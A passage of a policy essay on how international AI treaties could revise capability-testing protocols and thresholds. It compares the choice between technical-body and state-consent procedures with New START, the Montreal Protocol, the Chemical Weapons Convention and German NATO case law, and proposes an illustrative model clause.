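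Any design that only prompts a decision is weak if the response needs every state's agreement, because B's government can then block the response instead of the protocol. The other governments would still gain a published finding that they could act on individually, for instance by keeping the model out of their own markets. The treaty could give the finding more force by suspending sales of a model for sixty days after a bad result unless the states voted otherwise. But a developer would experience the suspension as a breach with a time limit, and the argument about consent would begin again.

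Under the other compromise, states would consent once, at ratification, to testing with "state-of-the-art" elicitation. Adopting a new scaffold would then count as applying the treaty, not revising it. Each parliament would know that the test would get harder, so a government could no longer claim it had accepted only the burden of the original protocol.

States would be accepting a great deal in advance, because the phrase sets no limit on cost. Suppose the drafters add a limit of $1,000 of computing per task. At $20 per million tokens, that buys 50 million tokens. If the price falls to $4, the same $1,000 buys 250 million. The test becomes harder without any revision, and none of the five tests would detect a change. The states may want this, since attackers benefit from the same fall in price, but they should know about it when they sign.

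Words like "state-of-the-art" also leave room for dispute. Stelling and colleagues scored every company they assessed below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and found that companies often relied on terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They warn that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, they can all let their standards slip together. Similarly, if a protocol requires developers to match the best known testing methods, they can keep that standard low by not publishing the methods that work best on their own models.

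### What a purpose test lets through

Under the purpose test, the technical body decides seven of the nine revisions in the table, including the lower threshold. Only the new hazard clearly goes to the states. The two drafts linked to MIRI combine this test with a test by nature, since their technical organs can change definitions and methods but not purposes.

Scher and colleagues define the compute limits in Article II, and Article IV explicitly allows the technical body to change them. Cutting the training ceiling from 10^24 operations to 10^22 would ban every training run that now needs approval. The cut would still pass the purpose test, because it would do more than the old ceiling to prevent superintelligence. A very large increase might fail, because it would defeat that purpose. The test therefore gives some protection against drastic loosening but none against tightening, however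 severe.

According to the commentary, the agreement resists pressure to relax its thresholds because changes need consensus on the Executive Council. That protection depends on American and Chinese votes and does not protect the other parties. The commentary also says a real agreement would probably keep many of its figures out of the main text, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of inspections to separate agreements. Article XIV defines amendments as revisions to the main body and articles, so moving a threshold to an annex would leave it less protected.

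The draft might even allow the new hazard to be added. Its aim is to prevent superintelligence, and a limit on help with biological weapons would not obviously serve that aim. But its "dangerous AI activities" include any precursor that substantially raises the risk of superintelligence, and the technical body's work may modify that definition. The body could, for example, present a ban on systems that are good at persuasion as a ban on a precursor.

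Scher and colleagues suggest that their draft could be made more flexible by adding language like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which treats administrative and technical changes separately. A rule that sorted changes only by whether they are administrative or technical would stop the technical body from lowering a threshold, but not from adopting a new scaffold, raising the budget tenfold or changing the rules on cheating, because those all count as technical changes.

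Article XIV of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website first counts revisions to the purpose of the articles as amendments, then says that "fundamental" revisions to their purposes require an amendment. A Council majority could cite the second sentence to argue that a modest change of purpose needs no amendment, and an objecting state could cite the first to argue that it does. The article also reserves voting procedures for amendment, while Scher and colleagues reserve the governance structure. Both lists are short, and neither includes thresholds or testing methods.

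Scholefield and colleagues propose that AI safety institutes specify and revise the threshold, decide how to calculate it and add other metrics if they wish. The proposal does not distinguish between kinds of revision. The threshold only triggers audits, which makes this delegation easier to defend. But the institutes also decide what risk is unacceptable, so a change in their testing methods could lead to a pause without any revision of the threshold. The proposal's list of governments with institutes, from early 2025, does not include China, although Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs China to be effective. A state without an institute would need some other way to take part.

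### A model clause

The clause below is illustrative and is not taken from any treaty or published draft. It lists the few changes that need every state's consent and applies an effect test with a margin to all others.

1. The technical body may revise the testing protocol. It shall publish its reasons, and the scores of the ten models closest to the threshold under the old and new protocols. The revision takes effect after 60 days, unless paragraph 2 or 3 applies.
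2. A revision that changes the hazards covered, a threshold, the rule for what counts as success, or the access that testers may require takes effect only when every party has accepted it through its own treaty-making process.
3. Any other revision that moves the score of any of the ten models by more than one-tenth takes effect only if two-thirds of the parties vote for it. The technical body shall measure the movement from the protocol that the parties last approved.
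4. Until a revision takes effect, the old protocol decides whether a model is in breach. The technical body may run the new protocol and report the results. The parties shall meet within 30 days of any result at or above the threshold.

The last sentence of paragraph 3 prevents the technical body from making a large change in small steps. Four revisions that each raised a score by 9% would raise it by 41%, enough to take a model's score from 40 to 56. Paragraph 3 requires a vote rather than every state's consent, because a veto over every effective scaffold would let the state with the most dangerous model keep the weakest test. Paragraph 4 borrows the idea of a test that prompts a decision.

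To see how the clause works, suppose again that the threshold on the harder GAIA questions is 65% and that the technical body wants to adopt the planner, actor and rater scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7's score rises from 56% to 70%, a relative gain of 25%, so the revision goes to a vote. Opus stays legal in the meantime, but the body reports the 70% score and the parties have to meet. If the United States votes against the change and loses, it must accept the stricter test, a possibility it agreed to when it ratified paragraph 3. If the scaffold had made little difference, as Claude Code did in METR's comparison, the technical body could have adopted it alone.

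The clause works less well when leaked tasks are replaced. METR's switch to private tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to about 7, a far larger change than for most other models. The clause would require a vote on this routine precaution because of that single result. If the limit were ten hours, the switch would also bring Opus 4.6 back into compliance, so rival governments could vote to keep the leaked tasks. Drafters could exempt repairs from paragraph 3, but the technical body and the states would then have to agree on what counts as a repair.

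## Who settles a dispute over whether a change is technical?

Governments could describe METR's switch to private tasks as a repair or as a loosening of the limit, and no definition of "repair" would stop them from arguing about it, because someone has to apply the definition to each revision. Each side will favour the label that gives it enough votes to win, so the power to choose the label can matter more than the content of the test.

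Suppose 60 states belong to an AI agreement and all of them vote. An amendment needs all 60, and a technical change needs two-thirds, or 40. If classing a revision as technical takes k votes, the fast procedure takes t votes and an amendment takes a, then the supporters of a revision need

min(a, max(k, t))

votes. If a simple majority of 31 can class the revision as technical, they need 40, the same number as if nobody had to classify it at all. If classification takes 50 votes, they need 50. If it takes all 60, every state has a veto and the fast procedure works only when no state objects to using it. A vote on classification therefore protects objecting states only if it requires more votes than the fast procedure does.

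### Four possible deciders

The technical body knows the tests best and can decide quickly. But if it both writes a new scaffold and rules that the change is technical, it decides the limits of its own authority.

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of all parties settles a contested annex change with a single decision on whether the change is technical and whether to adopt it. In the formula, k equals t, so supporters need no extra votes to have the change classed as technical. A single decision also encourages states that like a change to call it technical. If 45 of 60 states wanted a new scaffold but only 35 thought it was technical, separate honest votes on the two questions would send it to the amendment procedure, whereas a single vote would probably adopt it.

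A court or arbitrator would be more neutral than a conference of governments, some of which host the companies concerned. But the European dispute over car emissions lasted almost six years without settling the main question, and an AI model would be out of date long before then. Arbitrators could work faster if the treaty gave them a number to check, such as the one-tenth margin in the model clause. They could have an independent laboratory rerun the test on the ten models, then rule within weeks. A number would not help them decide whether replacing leaked tasks counts as a repair.

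If a treaty names nobody to settle such disputes, each government decides for itself. When Russia signed New START, it stated that the treaty was viable only if the United States did not build up its missile defences. The US Senate answered in its resolution of ratification that the statement did not bind the United States and that better defences would not justify a Russian withdrawal. Both governments joined the treaty with these incompatible readings on record. Under an AI agreement, one government could likewise call a new testing protocol an invalid amendment while the others treated its company's model as illegal under that protocol.

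### The Senate and New START's commission

New START let the Bilateral Consultative Commission make some changes to the Protocol without ratification and decide which changes qualified. In 2010 Stephen Hadley, formerly George W. Bush's national security adviser, called this power "troubling" and urged the Senate to forbid the Commission to use it. Ford (2010), in *"New START" and Missile Defense*, reported this objection and added that the Commission could redefine its own authority without a Senate vote, because the Protocol contained the rules on its role. The Heritage Foundation's *Twelve Flaws of New START That Will Be Difficult to Fix* warned that the Commission's broad mandate could let it impose new limits on American missile defences.

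The State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation answered that the Commission could "in no way" change substantive rights or obligations. It pointed out that several other arms control treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, similarly allowed technical changes, and that any amendment would still go to the Senate.

This answer repeated the limit on the Commission's power but did not name anyone outside the Commission who could enforce it. The Commission's work was confidential unless both sides agreed to release it, though its written agreements were not normally confidential. Senators could therefore expect to read a change after the two governments agreed on it, but not the discussion of whether it was an amendment.

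The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26 and added its own check, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). The president had to consult the two senior members of the Foreign Relations Committee, at least 15 days before certain Commission meetings, on whether a proposal amounted to an amendment. The Senate also named some changes that would need its consent whatever the Commission called them, including any further limit on deploying missile defences.

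The consultation condition gave senators notice but no power to block a change. It applied to proposals for improving the treaty's "viability or effectiveness" and to questions about new kinds of strategic weapon, but it did not mention the Commission's separate power to change the Protocol. As worded, it covered the 2014 measuring test for the covers on Trident missiles but not the 2017 change to the list of radiation detectors.

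Even so, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith was surprised that the White House had accepted the committee's version of these terms. In Lawfare's *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments*, he called them "extraordinary, and in some respects unprecedented" restrictions on a president's power to interpret an arms control treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *Advice and Consent* criticized the draft resolution because much of it consisted of non-binding declarations. The final text has the same weakness, since its declaration that the president should submit any material reinterpretation of the treaty to the Senate expresses only the Senate's intent.

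A legislature could attach a similar list to an AI agreement. The senators of 2010 already knew they wanted to protect missile defence, but a legislature could hardly name a scaffold that nobody had written yet. It would have to list the effects of a revision instead, such as barring a model already on sale in its country.

Countries can also classify the same step differently under their own constitutions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), President Biden extended the treaty for five years in 2021 without asking the Senate, because the treaty's text provided for an extension. The Russian parliament had to pass legislation for the extension. Even if every party to an AI agreement accepted that a revision was technical, some might still need a vote at home before applying it.

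### Courts in the United States and Germany

National courts may also have to decide what effect a revision has in domestic law. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted it so that developed countries had to stop producing and consuming the chemical by 2005, except for critical uses that the parties approved. For 2005 they approved 8,942 tonnes for the United States, of which up to 7,659 could come from new production and consumption.

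The parties had also decided that countries should allow new production only where existing stocks were insufficient. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still allowed the full 7,659 tonnes, although the record suggested that American stocks were at least as large as the entire 8,942 tonnes. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued, arguing that the EPA had violated the parties' decisions and therefore the law.

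The court held that the decisions were not law that a federal court could enforce. If they were, it reasoned, Congress would have either given law-making power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate. The judges avoided that constitutional problem by treating the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiation. As an example, they imagined that the United States had ratified a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and that diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody, they reasoned, would think that the agreement had changed American law. The court's suggestion that enforcing the decisions might improperly delegate law-making power drew a good deal of comment from lawyers, according to Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006).

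The ruling leaves room for other kinds of change. Congress included adjustments in its definition of the Montreal Protocol when it wrote the treaty into American law, and both sides in the case agreed that the decisions at issue were not adjustments. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited" and stressed that the decisions filled gaps in the treaty rather than interpreting an ambiguous term.

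The wording of an AI treaty could therefore affect how an American court treats a revised protocol. If the treaty said only that the parties would agree on a testing method later, the court could call it an "agreement to agree" and refuse to enforce the method. An American company could then keep selling a model that put the United States in breach. If the treaty required "state-of-the-art" elicitation, a new protocol might at least help a court interpret those words.

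Congress could instead pass a law adopting the protocol and all its future revisions, though the judges' doubts about delegation would give a developer grounds to challenge it. It could also tie domestic rules to the protocol as it stands on a given date. For methyl bromide, Congress told the EPA to follow a schedule no stricter than the Montreal Protocol's as it stood on 21 October 1998.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2001) gave the government more freedom. In April 1999 NATO's leaders approved a new Strategic Concept, which provided for military operations in crises where nobody had attacked a member state. The government did not seek the consent of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The parliamentary group of the PDS, a left-wing party, argued that the Concept amended the NATO Treaty.

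The judges examined whether the governments had meant to amend the treaty and whether the new text clearly conflicted with the old one, and held that a document's name and form do not determine whether it amends a treaty. They accepted that the crisis operations were an important expansion of NATO's tasks which the treaty had not implied. Yet they classed the Concept as a "further development" of the treaty, so it did not need the Bundestag's consent.

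The government still had to stay within what the court called the treaty's integration programme, the commitments that parliament accepted when it approved the treaty. The court would find a violation only if a development infringed the treaty's essential structural decisions or abandoned its purpose of keeping peace. The Concept did neither. Under a similar standard for AI, a new scaffold would count as development, and a lower threshold probably would too.

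The judges admitted that governments could gradually change a treaty's content in this way, but relied on parliament's other powers to prevent abuse. The Bundestag could question ministers, control the budget and, above all, vote on every deployment of German troops. Parliament would have no such vote after an AI test was revised, unless national law required one before the government ordered a company to withdraw its model.

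Sauer (2002), in *Die NATO und das Verfassungsrecht*, thought the court had missed a chance to strengthen parliament's role. In a case about German forces in Afghanistan, the Federal Constitutional Court (2007) rejected another claim that the government had developed the NATO Treaty beyond parliament's authorisation.

The German judges also held that when parliament approves a treaty, it orders that decisions taken under the treaty be applied in Germany. The same revision to an AI test might therefore take effect in Germany but have no force in American courts until Congress acted. The comparison is loose because the German constitution has special provisions for security alliances.

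### When one state objects

Suppose the threshold is 50 out of 100 hacking tasks solved, and the technical body adopts a new scaffold. Country X's leading model rises from 44 to 58, Country Y's rises from 46 to 48, and all the others stay below 50. Starace's results show that a difference of this size is realistic. X calls the new protocol an amendment and refuses to accept it.

A year later, X and Y each have a new model that scores 47 under the old protocol and 60 under the new one. What happens to the three models depends on the treaty's rule for objections:

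| Rule | X's current model (44, then 58) | X's next model (47 or 60) | Y's next model (47 or 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X can veto the protocol | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| X can opt out | Legal | Legal | In breach |
| A majority binds X, which stays | In breach | In breach | In breach |
| A majority binds X, which leaves | Outside the treaty | Outside the treaty | In breach |

The veto also protects models other than the one X wanted to save. Everyone now knows that the old test misses something, but Y's next model passes it too. Y supported the new scaffold when Y had nothing to lose, but a year later Y has a reason to oppose it. The longer a weak test stays in force, the more governments may depend on it.

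An earlier arms control commission shows how long a deadlock can last. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the ABM Treaty, and American officials raised it repeatedly in the treaty's joint commission. Ford recounts that Soviet diplomats denied the breach and insisted that the commission was the only proper place to discuss it. Moscow agreed to dismantle the radar only at the end of the 1980s, and Ford doubts that the treaty had much to do with it. He thought in 2010 that such bodies were more likely to be paralysed than captured by collusion. The Krasnoyarsk dispute was about compliance, but a state that likes the existing test could stall a revision in the same way.

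An opt-out keeps X in the treaty and lets everyone else use the better test, but it creates two red lines. Y must withdraw a model with the same abilities as one X may sell, which gives Y's developers a reason to move to X. Y could opt out too, and if enough countries did, the new protocol would apply only where it affected no developer.

The exemptions for methyl bromide are a more controlled opt-out. The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes in February 2003, and two expert groups reviewed the request. The parties deadlocked over exemptions that November and settled on 8,942 tonnes at a special meeting in March 2004. The permission covered one year, so the parties had to decide again for 2006.

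An AI agreement could similarly let X sell its current model for a year, with conditions, while requiring its next model to pass the new test. The exemption would still need a domestic law to support it. After the American ruling, the parties could press the United States to use up its stocks, but American judges would not order it to.

Majority rule gives one answer for every country, provided that X stays. But X must withdraw its leading model while its rivals keep theirs, so it will suspect that the others chose the scaffold to cause this. The technical body could reduce this suspicion by testing every model with several scaffolds and counting each one's best score. Different models do best with different scaffolds, so this protocol would be harder to aim at one company. It would also raise more scores and might put Y's model in breach.

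Whether X stays depends on what it would lose by leaving. If X is a leading AI power, its departure would end the others' control over the model that worried them, so its threat to leave can work as an informal veto. A small country with one AI company has much less leverage. Ford thought Russia's statement on missile defence had a similar purpose. He expected Moscow to threaten withdrawal whenever the United States planned new defences, even if the treaty allowed them. A long notice period, or the surrender of chips that Scher and colleagues propose, would make leaving harder. But governments that expect to be outvoted might then refuse to join.

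### Temporary measures that lapse

A treaty could also let a revision take effect at once but expire unless the parties confirm it. Scher and colleagues give their Director-General a 30-day power of this kind over compute limits. In the scaffold case, the technical body would put the new protocol into force for, say, 90 days, and X's model would come off the market while the governments argued.

The main advantage is that nobody has to classify the revision first. If the scaffold has exposed a real danger, the public has some protection during the dispute. The technical body can't make lasting law on its own, and those who want the tougher test have to win support for it by a fixed date. X also has less reason to leave over a 90-day suspension than over a permanent ban.

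The outcome may depend on whether a new protocol lapses unless states confirm it or stands unless they reject it. Suppose 50 states vote and either decision needs a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. If 30 states support the protocol, it lapses under the first rule and stands under the second. The two rules give opposite results whenever between 17 and 33 states are in favour. A treaty therefore favours the developer if it lets measures lapse by default, and the technical body if it lets them stand.

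A 90-day measure would have expired before governments resolved the deadlock over methyl bromide, which lasted about four months. A longer period would give parliaments time to debate, but X's developer could lose its customers to Y's in the meantime, and a vote in X's favour would not bring them back. If the measure lapses, a model that has publicly failed the better test goes back on sale with the treaty's approval. The technical body might be tempted to adopt the same protocol again the next day, which would make a temporary power permanent. Drafters could prevent this by requiring new evidence for any renewal.

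A temporary measure should only make the test stricter. If a looser protocol took effect for 90 days, a developer could publish a model's weights during that time, and restoring the old protocol would not recall the copies.
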